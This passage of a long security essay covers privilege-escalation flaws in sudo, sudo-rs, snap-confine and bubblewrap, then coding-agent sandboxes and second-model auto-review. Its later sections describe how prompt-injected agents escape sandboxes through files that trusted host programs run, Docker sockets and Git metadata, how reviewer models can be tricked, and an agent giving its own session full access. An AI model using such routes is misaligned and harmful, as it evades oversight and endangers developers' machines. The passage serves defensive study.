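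Edge saw complacency in how long the error had survived, since it might have been found by a careful reading of the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. The criticism is fair, because sudo's source code was public and the program was on a vast number of machines, yet no one had examined those few lines closely enough. Edge also passed on a complaint from the journalist Hanno Böck that sudo is much more complicated than such a tool should be. The next two flaws support his complaint, because both were in features that few people used.

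### A directory chosen by the caller

Linux does not let ordinary users change a setuid program's root directory, but versions of sudo affected by CVE-2025-32463 made the change for them.

In 2020, sudo 1.9.3 added an option that lets a user run a command with a different root directory. The option was off unless an administrator enabled it in sudoers, according to the release notes copied in NewReleases' *github sudo-project/sudo SUDO_1_9_3*. Sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller (2025), explained in *CVE-2025-32463* that version 1.9.14 changed sudo so that it switched to the user's chosen directory to find the command while it was still evaluating the rules.

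The danger came from how sudo looks up users and groups. For these lookups, programs on most Linux systems consult a configuration file that lists where the information is and which code libraries can fetch it. Once sudo had switched directories, it looked for this file under the user's directory. A user could put a file there naming their own library, and sudo would load the library and run its code as root.

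Leaving the option disabled did not protect a system, because sudo acted on the user's choice of directory before checking whether the user was allowed to choose one. The attacker again needed no entry in sudoers. The flaw affected only systems that use that kind of configuration file, which includes most Linux distributions.

The flaw affected sudo versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17. Debian was packaging version 1.9.12 in January 2023, so the flaw was less than two and a half years old when Miller announced the fix on 30 June 2025. Version 1.9.17p1 undid the change that introduced it. Miller also marked the option as deprecated, intending to remove it, because the way sudo finds commands made it error-prone and hardly anyone seemed to use it.

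On 2 October 2025, three months after the fix, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned of reported attacks using the flaw in *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* (2025). The alert does not give the number of victims or identify the attackers.

### A rule written for another machine

On the same day, Miller announced CVE-2025-32462, which Mirch had also found. An organisation with many machines often writes a single sudoers file and copies it to all of them. Each rule can name the machine where it applies, so the same file might give Alice full root rights on a test server and none on the server that handles customers' payments.

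Sudo has an option that shows users what they may do on a different machine. According to *CVE-2025-32462* (Miller, 2025), the option was meant only for listing permissions, but sudo also accepted it when running a command. Sudo then checked the rules for the machine the user had named, but ran the command on the local machine. A user with sudo rights on a test server could therefore use them to become root on a payment server. The policy check relied on a hostname supplied by the caller, even though sudo already had the real one.

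Fewer people could exploit this flaw than the other two, because the attacker needed a sudoers rule that named a different machine. Rules that applied to every machine, or only to the current one, were safe. Most of the risk therefore falls on organisations that manage permissions centrally, including those that keep the rules in a directory server instead of a file. The flaw affected every version from 1.8.8 on, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-27465* (2025) puts its age at more than 12 years. Version 1.9.17p1 fixes it by restricting the option to listing, its intended use.

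### Sudo-rs: a safer language and fewer features

The three flaws suggest two remedies. One is a memory-safe language, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. This would have prevented the takeover in the 2021 flaw and at worst made sudo crash. It would not have prevented either flaw from 2025, because in both cases sudo ran its code as written. The other remedy is to leave out the features involved, which would have prevented both 2025 flaws.

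Sudo-rs applies both remedies. Prossimo, a project that rewrites critical software in safer languages, hired two consultancies in 2022 to write a new version of sudo in Rust. The Trifecta Tech Foundation, a nonprofit, took over development in 2024. The developers may leave out features that serve only unusual or outdated practices, an approach Ubuntu describes as "less is more." They also work with Todd Miller, who has maintained the original sudo for over thirty years.

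Aas points out that sudo-rs had neither of the features behind the 2025 flaws. Its developers had left out little-used features in general to give attackers less to work with. The absence of these two is stronger evidence for that approach because the developers had not suspected them in particular and had left them out before anyone reported the flaws.

Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, was the first major Linux distribution to make sudo-rs the default. It was partly a trial for Ubuntu 26.04, the long-term release of April 2026, which also uses sudo-rs by default. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu 26.04 LTS delivers memory-safe system tools and live patching* gives April 2031 as the end of that release's standard support. Administrators can switch back to the original sudo in both releases. In 2025 Ubuntu planned to make sudo-rs the only version in its main software archive from release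 26.10.

The Rust version of sudo started with a short feature list, which has since grown. Before switching to it, Ubuntu paid for several additions that its users needed, including sudoedit, the mode that had exposed the memory error in the original sudo. The Rust version doesn't share that error, but the additions show how hard it is to keep a program small once millions of people depend on it.

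Within weeks of the release, Ubuntu had to publish fixes for two flaws in sudo-rs (*USN-7867-1*, 10 November 2025). With one flaw, if someone began to type a password and then waited too long, sudo-rs could print the typed characters on the screen. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-64170* adds that part of the password might also end up in a history file.

The other flaw affected sites that require the password of the account a user wants to act as, instead of the user's own. Like the original sudo, sudo-rs remembers a successful login for a while so that people don't have to retype their password for each command. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) explains that sudo-rs recorded the user who made the request instead of the account whose password they had typed. Someone who knew one account's password could then act as any other account the rules allowed them to use, without knowing its password. Saltzer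 and Schroeder warned about this problem with remembered checks in 1975.

Neither was a memory error, so no one could have expected Rust to catch them. The login flaw does support the case for fewer features, because versions of sudo-rs before 0.2.5 did not yet offer the setting and so were safe from it. Version 0.2.10 fixed the flaw. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-46718* records another logic error from earlier in 2025, which let users with permission to run as little as one command list other users' permissions.

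All three were much less serious than the flaws in the original sudo. None gave root to a user without any sudo rights, and Ubuntu's entry lists the login flaw as medium severity, with a score of 4.4 out of 10. The record so far is encouraging, and sudo-rs has had an external audit. But sudo-rs has been a default for little more than a year, and the worst flaw in the original took more than nine years to find.

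### Objections to the missing features

Many of the features that sudo-rs lacks are security features to the people who use them. In the most serious complaint, *sudo-rs breaks SSSD centralized sudo rules*, Stark (2025) reported that rules from a central server stopped working after switching to sudo-rs, because it reads only local sudoers files. Stark was running a home network but expected most businesses to find this unacceptable.

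In the discussion of Ubuntu's plan, one of the project's developers answered a similar complaint by saying that separate tools are better at distributing rules. Other maintainers have also had difficulty with this part of sudo. Debian is dropping its version of sudo that reads rules directly from a directory server because it lacks people with the time and knowledge to maintain it. Debian recommends that its users move to SSSD, a program that fetches the rules for sudo, but this is the arrangement Stark found broken.

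Other users miss the email that the original sudo sends an administrator after a failed attempt to use it. One, commenting under Ubuntu's *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka*, called its absence a step back for security. The same user noticed that sudo-rs reported the unsupported email setting by printing the line from sudoers, which showed the administrators' email addresses to anyone who ran the command. However, the code for sending email made the original sudo dangerous in combination with AppArmor. Sudo-rs also can't record and replay whole sessions, which some organisations do for auditing. One Identity's *Sudo.rs is the default sudo in Ubuntu 25.10 (Questing Quokka)* says that the company's commercial add-on for sudo doesn't support sudo-rs.

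A more recent argument is about how precisely a sudo rule can describe a command. Holwerda (2026), in *The Ubuntu 26.04 Rust sudo is not compatible with standard sudo*, discusses a complaint by Chris Siebenmann, who manages many machines. The original sudo lets a rule list the exact letters allowed at a given position in an argument, so a user can be limited to four harmless variants of a mail command. Sudo-rs, the Rust version, accepts only a wildcard that matches anything. Holwerda objects that it has kept the most dangerous pattern and removed the narrow ones.

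According to It's FOSS's *sudo vs sudo-rs*, the limits on wildcards are meant to prevent common mistakes in sudoers. This is reasonable, since a pattern can easily match more than its author intended. An administrator can still write out the four commands in full, but one with hundreds of such rules to convert might allow any argument instead. The simpler privileged helper would then enforce a weaker policy.

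Detailed controls have their own flaws, though. The original sudo can check both the command a user runs and any program that command starts. According to a 2026 entry in the Nixpkgs security tracker, one form of this feature did not check one of the Linux system calls that start programs, so users could run programs that their rules denied.

Leaving a feature out of sudo-rs doesn't always remove its risk from the machine. If a separate tool copies sudoers files to every server, that tool needs permission to write them, and anyone who controls it can grant themselves root on all of them. The tool is as much a part of the trusted computing base as the feature it replaces. Its advantage over code inside sudo is that ordinary users don't need to be able to start it or choose its input.

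### Run0 and other ways to avoid setuid

Sudo-rs is still a setuid program, so it runs as root while reading every request. Run0, which systemd's developers released in 2024, is not a setuid program. Systemd starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions, and its main process already runs as root whenever the machine is on.

When Alice uses run0, it runs under her own user ID and has no special authority. It sends systemd a request to start a command as root. Systemd checks with polkit, a daemon that holds rules about who may do what and can prompt for a password. If polkit authorizes the request, systemd starts the command itself and connects it to Alice's terminal.

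The benefit is that the privileged side receives less from the caller. A setuid program starts as the caller's own process, with the environment settings, working directory and open files that the caller arranged, and its author has to anticipate anything in them that might be hostile. With run0, the command starts as a child of systemd and inherits almost nothing from Alice. The code that interprets her typed options runs with only her privileges, so exploiting a memory error there would give her no additional ones.

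But a program with root's authority must still read Alice's message and act on it. Systemd has to interpret the message correctly, the message system has to identify its sender, and polkit has to apply the right rule. A mistake in any of them could give her root. The flaw in sudo's host option came from relying on information the caller supplied, and a daemon can do that just as easily as a setuid program.

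In an agent sandbox, the no_new_privs setting stops sudo from gaining root privileges, but it doesn't stop run0, which only sends a request to a daemon outside the sandbox. The agent can make that request if the sandbox lets it reach the system's message service. Only polkit's rules and the password prompt then keep the agent from gaining root, so whoever builds the sandbox must block access to the message service separately.

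## snap-confine, a privileged program that builds sandboxes

Unlike sudo, which gives a user extra authority for one command, a sandbox launcher starts a program with less authority than its user has. Its code still needs as much care as sudo's, because ordinary users can start the launcher, and it runs with root's powers, or something close to them, until the sandbox is ready.

Snap-confine launches snaps, which are self-contained application packages in a format that Canonical designed. Ubuntu includes snap-confine by default. The snapd daemon installs snaps and writes security rules for each application, and snap-confine builds the sandbox when someone opens the application.

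### What has to happen before an application starts

The documentation on Snapcraft, the snap project's site, lists the steps in order. The first sets environment variables that give the locations of the application's files, and it needs no privilege. If the snap has access to particular hardware, its processes go into a device cgroup, a group that the kernel allows to open only certain devices. The application then gets a private view of the file system, a private directory for temporary files and its own set of terminals. The last steps install a system-call filter and start the application under its AppArmor profile. According to the *snap-confine* manual page on ManKier, the launcher does not run if the filter or the profile is missing.

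Ordinary users could not do most of this themselves. In the request *AUDIT-0*, Zygmunt Krynicki, one of snap-confine's developers, asked openSUSE to accept snap-confine as a setuid-root program because it has to manipulate AppArmor, several kinds of cgroup and the mount namespace, which holds the private view of the file system. He added that snap-confine has its own AppArmor profile to limit what it can do with root's authority.

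An unprivileged process can install a system-call filter only after turning on no_new_privs. Ubuntu's *Snap confinement* explains that snap-confine leaves that setting off, so it needs privilege to install the filter. Leaving the setting off also lets setuid programs inside a snap gain privileges, within the limits of the snap's AppArmor profile.

### A deleted directory

Snap-confine keeps a temporary directory for each snap, containing a subdirectory that snap-confine needs to build the sandbox. Systemd-tmpfiles, a separate service, creates temporary directories when the machine starts and later deletes files left unused for some time.

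Qualys found CVE-2026-3888, and Ubuntu made it public on 17 March 2026. The vulnerability arose because the cleanup service also deleted snap-confine's inner directory, and a local user could then create a new one in its place. Snap-confine did not detect the substitution, and the next time it built that sandbox, it mounted the user's files as root, which allowed the user to run code as root.

Ubuntu's *Snapd* announcement for March attributes the flaw to "two otherwise secure programs". The snap-confine program used a directory it had made for itself, and the cleanup service deleted old files correctly. To see the danger, a reviewer had to know that the cleanup rules covered a directory that a root program would use again.

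An attacker had to wait until the directory had gone unused for 30 days on Ubuntu 24.04, or 10 days on 25.10. Qualys' *CVE-2026-3888* scores the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and rates the attack's complexity as high because of this delay. The delay gives some protection against an intruder who might soon lose access, but very little against someone with a permanent account on the machine.

The flaw affected default installations of Ubuntu 24.04 and 25.10, and the development version of 26.04. Ubuntu also updated releases 16.04 to 22.04, which were safe by default but could be vulnerable if an administrator had changed the settings.

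The fix was a new configuration file that tells the cleanup service to leave the inner directory alone. In the first version for Ubuntu 24.04, one line lacked its opening letter and the service rejected it. Users noticed the error message, and Ubuntu published a correction the same day, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3888* (2026). This cleanup configuration file is now part of the trusted computing base that keeps ordinary users from becoming root.

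### A flaw that came from reducing privilege

In the summer of 2025, snapd's developers stopped giving snap-confine full root authority. Linux lets a packager attach selected capabilities to a program file, much as the setuid bit attaches the owner's identity. Snapcraft's *Snapd 2.70 Release Update* says the new snap-confine runs as the user who started it, with only some of its former capabilities, which it turns on and off as it works. The developers wanted better control over a privileged program, and the change follows the principle of least privilege.

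The remaining powers were very broad. Qualys' *Local Privilege Escalation in set-capabilities versions of snap-confine (CVE-2026-8933)* (2026) lists ten Linux capabilities in the version for Ubuntu 26.04. They include the powers to ignore the permission bits on any file, change any file's owner, switch to another user ID and mount file systems. Qualys calls the set "near-root". If an attacker took over the process, little except its AppArmor profile would prevent them from becoming root. The reduction is more useful against the launcher's own mistakes, because a mistaken operation fails if the power it needs is off at the time. Sudo gets the same limited benefit when it gives up root temporarily.

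The change also affected who owned the files and directories that snap-confine created. They had belonged to root when it was a setuid-root program, but the new version ran with the caller's user ID, so they initially belonged to the caller. Snap-confine transferred them to root almost at once, but until it did, an ordinary user controlled some of the files and directories that a program with near-root privileges was using to build a sandbox. A user who interfered at that moment could redirect snap-confine's work and become root. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first.

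The older setuid version did not have this flaw, because the caller never owned the files. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8933* (2026) confirms that only the version with Linux capabilities was vulnerable. This flaw's severity score is also 7.8, but its attack complexity is low because the attack required no month-long wait.

Qualys names Ubuntu Desktop 24.04, 25.10 and 26.04 as vulnerable, while Ubuntu's record lists 22.04, 24.04 and 26.04 as affected and 20.04 and earlier as unaffected. It is surprising that 24.04 is vulnerable, because its original package contained the safe setuid version. But snapd is also available as a snap, and that copy had the new, hardened launcher. Ubuntu's *Snapd* announcement for July says that machines update their snaps four times a day by default, so routine updates could bring that launcher and its flaw to 24.04.

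Root's authority has two parts that are easy to confuse. One is the set of operations that the kernel permits, which Linux capabilities divide up. The other comes from the user ID itself, which affects things such as who owns a new file and which other users may interfere with a running process. When snap-confine's developers reduced the first part, they also changed the second. Sendmail had a similar problem when its developers replaced root with a special group and its code for giving up privileges stopped working. At Tymshare, by contrast, old code became unsafe because it was given an additional license.

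Anyone who increases or reduces a helper's authority therefore has to check every place where the program creates a file, starts a process or relies on its identity, including in code that nobody has edited. Qualys found the flaw in a similar way, by returning to snap-confine after the March flaw and examining what had changed between Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. It reported the flaw on 22 April 2026, and Ubuntu released the fix on 21 July.

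This shows that a shorter list of privileges is weak evidence that a program is safe. It is not a good argument for going back to full root, since the setuid version of snap-confine also had root flaws.

The July update also corrected a flawed rule that snap-confine had been enforcing as written. Ubuntu's *USN-8579-1* (2026) explains that the default system-call filter did not stop a snap from creating setuid programs. A process running as root inside a snap could use this to gain root privileges outside it. Krynicki found this flaw, CVE-2026-15226, which has a severity score of 8.4, higher than the scores of the other two.

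### Earlier flaws in the launcher

- April 2016: Ubuntu's *USN-2956-1* (2016) describes a flaw in ubuntu-core-launcher, snap-confine's predecessor. It did not check its input properly, so a malicious snap with a specially chosen name could steal data from another snap.
- April 2019: Gerstner (2019), in *Security issues in snapcraft snap-confine set\*id binary*, reported a review for SUSE that found good code and three moderate flaws. Each snap's private temporary directory belonged to whoever had opened the snap first, who could then replace other users' files (CVE-2019-11502). Snap-confine also used root's authority to return to the caller's working directory, so callers could enter directories that were closed to them (CVE-2019-11503). AppArmor limited the damage from this one. An unusual directory name could also make snap-confine misread the kernel's list of mounted file systems, but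 Gerstner saw no workable attack.
- February 2022: Snap-confine would reuse an existing temporary directory even if it did not belong to root, as Qualys (2022) explained (CVE-2021-44731). Any local user could become root on a default Ubuntu installation. Qualys published a second flaw with it, a failure to check the location of the snap-confine program (CVE-2021-44730).
- November 2022: The patch for CVE-2021-44731 had introduced a new race condition (CVE-2022-3328), according to Abbasi's *Snapd Race Condition Vulnerability* (2022). Qualys combined it with two flaws in another program to become root on Ubuntu Server.

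Seven flaws in snap-confine itself have CVE numbers, including two from 2026, and five of the seven concern temporary directories. Every user can write to the system's shared temporary directory, so a root program that works there must check who controls each item every time it uses it. The 2022 patch suggests that this is hard even for people focused on the problem. SUSE's reviewers reviewed snapd again in 2025 and accepted it for openSUSE once its developers had resolved the remaining issues, and Qualys published the next two root flaws within a year.

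### Launchers without extra authority

Some launchers don't need root because they use user namespaces. Inside one, an ordinary user has root-like powers, which include mounting directories in a private view of the file system. The launcher then needs no more authority than its caller to build a sandbox.

Bubblewrap, which Flatpak uses to sandbox desktop applications, can work this way. Its *SECURITY.md* says that in this mode bubblewrap is not a security boundary between the user and the operating system, because a malicious user could write an equivalent tool. Bubblewrap has no extra authority in this mode, so a bug in it cannot give the user root, and it is not a privileged helper by the definition used so far.

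For years bubblewrap also had a setuid mode, for systems where ordinary users could not create user namespaces. Its *README.md* says that this mode kept only a few Linux capabilities and always accessed files as the calling user. snap-confine reduced its privileges less, because it combined the caller's user ID with the power to ignore file permissions. An attacker who redirects a launcher to another file gains nothing if the launcher can write only where its caller can. Bubblewrap also turns on no_new_privs, which snap-confine leaves off.

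But in 2016, 2020 and 2026, Bubblewrap's setuid mode led to flaws that could give users root access. McVittie (2026) reported the latest in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*. Bubblewrap ran part of the setup without privilege, as the calling user, so the caller could take control of that part through the system's debugging interface. Snap-confine was also open to interference because it ran code under the caller's identity.

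Debian had not installed bubblewrap as setuid by default since Debian 11. It said the machines at risk were most likely those whose administrators had turned off user namespaces as a precaution. bubblewrap's *Release 0.11.2* fixed the flaw and deprecated setuid mode, and current versions refuse to run as setuid programs.

A launcher without privilege can still build a faulty sandbox. A notice on the Openwall mailing list (2026) describes an August 2026 flaw in bubblewrap. When creating files for a sandbox, bubblewrap could follow a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) and create them on the host instead. A malicious Flatpak application could exploit this. Version 0.12.0 makes the kernel keep every such path within the sandbox's own file system. The flaw did not give root access, because bubblewrap running without privilege could write only where the user could.

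Chrome also moved from a setuid helper to user namespaces. Its older Linux sandbox relies on a small setuid program that creates namespaces, moves the browser's processes into an empty directory and then, according to Chromium's documentation, drops root. Chromium's *linux_sandboxing.md* lists user namespaces as the default on modern kernels and the setuid program as the option for old ones.

Snap-confine could not switch to user namespaces so easily. The owner of a user namespace has no control over the machine's device rules, and snaps can include services that run as root for the whole machine. All processes from one snap also normally share a view of the file system, even when they belong to different users. Bubblewrap has less to protect between runs because it creates a new, empty view for each run, which disappears when the last process exits.

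### What user namespaces expose

The drawback of this approach is that it gives every user access to more of the kernel. User namespaces let any user send requests to code that once took them only from root, such as the code for mounting file systems or changing firewall rules. A bug in that code may let the user become root on the real machine. Bubblewrap's documentation cites one such bug, CVE-2016-3135, and notes that Bubblewrap's setuid mode offered only a subset of what user namespaces allow, which did not include control of the firewall.

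When Gentoo packaged bubblewrap without setuid mode, one user, kfm (2018), complained that the decision was meant to improve safety but forced people to enable user namespaces, which increased the kernel's exposure.

Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* calls the user namespace setting "a trade-off between different security risks". Turning user namespaces off makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but it also prevents bubblewrap and web browsers from building their sandboxes. Debian and Ubuntu leave them on, but Ubuntu uses AppArmor rules to restrict which programs may create them. Qualys bypassed this restriction through AppArmor's policy flaw.

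Bubblewrap's current design is the better choice on most desktop machines, because once the kernel lets ordinary users create user namespaces, any program can do so, whichever launcher is present. A setuid launcher on such a machine adds another way to become root without closing the one through user namespaces. Kfm's objection is stronger on a server whose administrator can turn user namespaces off completely. There, a small setuid launcher could expose less code than the kernel would, if someone keeps reviewing it. Bubblewrap's developers have decided to stop doing so.

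Systemd version 258 instead has daemons do some of the setup for ordinary users. One of them, mountfsd, prepares directories for use in a caller's user namespace. The SUSE Security Team reviewed it in autumn 2025 and found no flaws, but one detail took a long time to settle. Mountfsd runs as root and starts a short-lived child process that joins the caller's namespace. According to the Linux manual, the caller should then have been able to take control of that child with debugging tools, but the kernel blocked this. The reviewers had to read kernel code to learn that it allows such access only if the child starts a new program after joining, a rule the manual doesn't mention. Mountfsd is safe as written, but a developer who later made the child run another program could expose it to attack without changing any permission checks.

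## Coding agents and the trusted programs outside their sandboxes

Coding agents largely avoid snap-confine's problem because their sandboxes rarely need a launcher with root privileges. Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, normally with no more authority than the developer who started the agent. But the program that runs the agent usually runs outside the sandbox with all of the developer's access, as do the developer's editor, Git tools and Docker. Most of the flaws that researchers reported in coding agents in 2026 were in how these outside programs handled the agent's requests and the files it wrote.

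### What each sandbox covers

Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox in the product's documentation. The equivalents for the other three tools are OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. With the sandbox on and the settings unchanged, shell commands face these limits:

| Tool | Mechanism | Where commands may write | Network |
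|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap on Linux | Project and temporary directories | Closed until the user or a second model approves a host |
| Codex | Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap and a system-call filter on Linux | Project and temporary directories | Closed |
| Cursor | Seatbelt on Macs, Landlock or bubblewrap on Linux | Project and temporary directories | Open to a built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
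| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt on Macs, or a container | Project directory | Open under the default Mac profile |

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless it is configured to stop instead. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Hooks, which are commands the user sets to run at certain points, have the user's full access.

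Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user forbids it. Cursor has the same default, but in October 2026 it added a mode that asks the user before the agent reads anything outside the project.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each block writes to some files inside the project directory. Codex makes the project's Git directory and its own settings directory read-only. Claude Code protects more files, including editor settings, shell startup files, and Git hooks and settings. It also protects against files that could make Git treat the project directory itself as a repository's internal data, and on Linux the sandbox deletes some of these if they appear while a command is running. Anthropic protects Claude Code's own settings because a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook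 that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox.

### Running a command outside the sandbox

When a sandboxed command fails in Claude Code, the model receives the error and may request to rerun the command outside the sandbox. In the ordinary modes, the user is asked to approve the request. In auto mode, a second model approves or denies it. Another mode always denies it, and the mode that skips permission prompts runs the command without approval. Users can turn these retries off, but before version 2.1.285 a project setting could turn them back on.

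Claude Code also lets users write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and these rules approve the retry too. Someone might approve a download tool, assuming the sandbox will limit where it connects, and so also allow it to run with no limits at all. Tymshare's license had the same defect, since the system accepted it for a purpose other than the one the engineers had granted it for.

Some programs never work inside the sandbox, so users can list commands that Claude Code should always run outside it. Docker is Anthropic's main example. Claude Code compares the list with the text of each command, and it runs a chain of commands outside the sandbox only if all of them match. Anthropic warns that an entry may cover an interpreter or a script in the project directory. The model can then write anything into a file and run it with the developer's full access.

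Codex asks for approval when a command needs to use the network or write outside the project. Users can approve the action once or, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, approve that type of action for the rest of the session. They can also write rules that allow every command that starts with a given prefix, or switch to a full-access mode with no sandbox or approval prompts.

Cursor has recommended a mode called Auto-review since May 2026. It runs shell commands in the sandbox when it can and sends the rest to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each one. If a restriction causes a sandboxed command to fail, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the classifier's review. After a refusal, the agent can try another approach or, if the action still seems reasonable, have Cursor ask the user. Commands on the user's allow list run without review and, according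 to earlier Cursor documentation, outside the sandbox.

Of the four designs, Gemini CLI's follows least privilege most closely. When the sandbox blocks a command, Gemini CLI shows the user a request that names the extra permissions the command needs, such as access to a particular directory or the network. If the user agrees, the command gets those permissions for that run only. The other restrictions remain, so an approved package installation can reach the network without being able to change every file the developer owns.

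### How the permission step differs from sudo

In these steps, as with sudo, a caller with limited authority has a program with more authority run one command. They share some of sudo's weaknesses. Codex can reuse an earlier approval, as sudo can reuse an earlier password entry, and a rule that matches commands by their text can match more commands than its author intended.

An agent's command outside the sandbox runs under the developer's ordinary account, so it gains less authority than it would with sudo, which usually runs commands as root. The risk is still serious if the developer's private keys, email and other projects all belong to that account.

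A more important difference is who writes the command. With sudo, Alice types it herself, and her password is evidence that she is present and intends to run the command. When an agent asks to leave its sandbox, the model has written the command and Alice only approves or rejects it. If a prompt injection shaped the request, her answer may be the last check before the command runs.

A developer approving an agent's command also learns less from its text than an administrator who lets a user run a script as root. The administrator has to keep that script where the user can't edit it, because otherwise the user could run anything as root. But an agent is supposed to edit scripts in its project directory. It can change the project's test script and then ask to run the tests, and the request will look the same whatever the script now contains. Cursor's classifier partly deals with this by reading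 files on the developer's machine, including a script that the command would run. The developer could read the script too, but probably won't after dozens of requests in a day.

### Review by a second model

OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, shortly before Cursor introduced a mode with the same name. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent approval prompts had been making users less safe. Some users switched to full access, while others approved commands they didn't understand or wrote very broad approval rules. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that starts with the name of the Python interpreter, which lets an agent run any Python program outside the sandbox. One person had set Codex to always allow starting another copy of itself with no sandbox.

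Turning on Auto-review does not change the main agent's sandbox or the rules about what needs approval. When the main agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, a separate Codex agent decides in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the conversation, which includes the user's messages and relevant tool results but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make its own read-only checks, and it may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

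When the reviewer refuses an action, the main agent gets the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. If the review hits an error or times out, the action does not run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

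OpenAI calculated the 99% approval rate on a sample of requests that users had themselves approved, so it mainly measures convenience and gives no information about attacks. Trębacz and colleagues used constructed cases to test those. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent moved data, weakened security or did something irreversible without being asked to. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, although the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious, and the researchers often agreed.

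These are good results, and a tired person clicking through prompts may well do worse. But an attacker who can place many injections needs only one approval. The reviewer also reads tool results, which can contain text from the same attacker who misled the main agent, so the two models' mistakes may be correlated. OpenAI's testers found ways to trick the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review does not guarantee security, and they do not expect systems of this type to provide firm guarantees in the future.

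OpenAI also found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted. At the time, its reviewer used GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. Cursor's classifier uses small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as a substitute. Small models make each review faster and cheaper, but OpenAI's finding suggests that Cursor loses some accuracy by using them.

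### Seven flaws in four tools

A reviewer sees only the actions that the agent asks to take outside the sandbox. In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published findings in which an agent misled by a prompt injection often didn't need to ask, because it wrote a file in the shared project directory and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it.

Pillar found seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, which is Google's code editor built around agents. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* gives the four groups into which Pillar sorted them, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes most of the fixes:

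- Incomplete deny lists: developers trusted a list of forbidden files or operations to cover every dangerous one, but the operating system and its tools offered alternatives that the list omitted. The durable fix is to list what the sandbox permits and refuse everything else, so that a forgotten entry stops a command from working instead of letting it out.
- Project settings that are really code: programs outside the sandbox trusted settings in the project directory as though the developer had written them, and ran the commands they contained. Cursor fixed one such flaw, in a settings file for hooks, in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124).
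- Command lists that trust a name: Codex treated a Git command for viewing changes as safe because of its name, although some of its arguments let it make changes. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid Pillar a bounty.
- Privileged daemons: Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI let sandboxed commands contact Docker's daemon, which accepted their requests and could run code on the host. The vendors have resolved the flaw, and the general remedy is to keep the daemon's socket, the connection point where it receives requests, out of the sandbox's reach.

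Cursor's hook settings were in the format that Claude Code uses for its own hooks. Anthropic's sandbox now blocks writes to those settings files because Claude Code runs the commands in them. Once Cursor ran commands from the same files, it needed the same protection. A list of dangerous files is therefore correct only for a particular set of programs, and it can become incomplete when a developer installs another tool or an existing one gains a feature.

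Pillar's other two Cursor findings worked the same way. Many Python projects contain a virtual environment, a directory with the project's own interpreter and libraries. The editor's Python extension automatically finds and runs that interpreter, so an agent that had altered it could run code outside the sandbox. In the second finding, Pillar used alternative Git metadata to get around Cursor's protection of Git's settings, which was based on their location.

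Rajani and colleagues would call the Python extension a confused deputy with an implicitly designated target. The agent only changes what the extension will find when it next looks for an interpreter. The extension's developers had no more reason to think about agent sandboxes than su's developers had to think about AppArmor.

Docker is harder to deal with because developers often need it. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket "effectively grants access to the host system", and advises users to run only selected Docker commands outside the sandbox. When its network proxy is on, Codex blocks connections to any local socket the user hasn't listed. In its documentation, Google still tells people who run Gemini CLI inside a container to share the host's Docker socket with it, so that Gemini CLI can start its sandbox as a separate container. Anyone who took over the Gemini CLI process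 could then control the host through the Docker daemon, even though the process runs in a container.

Pillar is right that any measure of the damage an agent can do has to include everything the agent can write that some program on the host will later trust. But its conclusion that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems was never really sandboxed is too strong. The same sandbox still stops an agent from reading protected files directly or deleting another project, and most files in a project directory never run automatically. Another security company, Cymulate, had described a similar method earlier that year, but Pillar's work in July added evidence that it affected several vendors at once.

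Each fix so far protects only particular files or commands, so a new editor extension could add a settings file that none of them covers. Pillar therefore recommends that companies also monitor which local programs run files that agents have created.

### A sandbox the agent could turn off

Coding agents in DeepSeek Harness, an open-source tool that runs them on a developer's machine, could change their own sandbox setting. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) attributes the discovery to the security firm OX. Sandboxed commands could reach the tool's local control interface for managing sessions, which required no login. After reading an attacker's text, an agent could use this interface to give its own session full access, which removed the limits on writing files and stopped all approval prompts.

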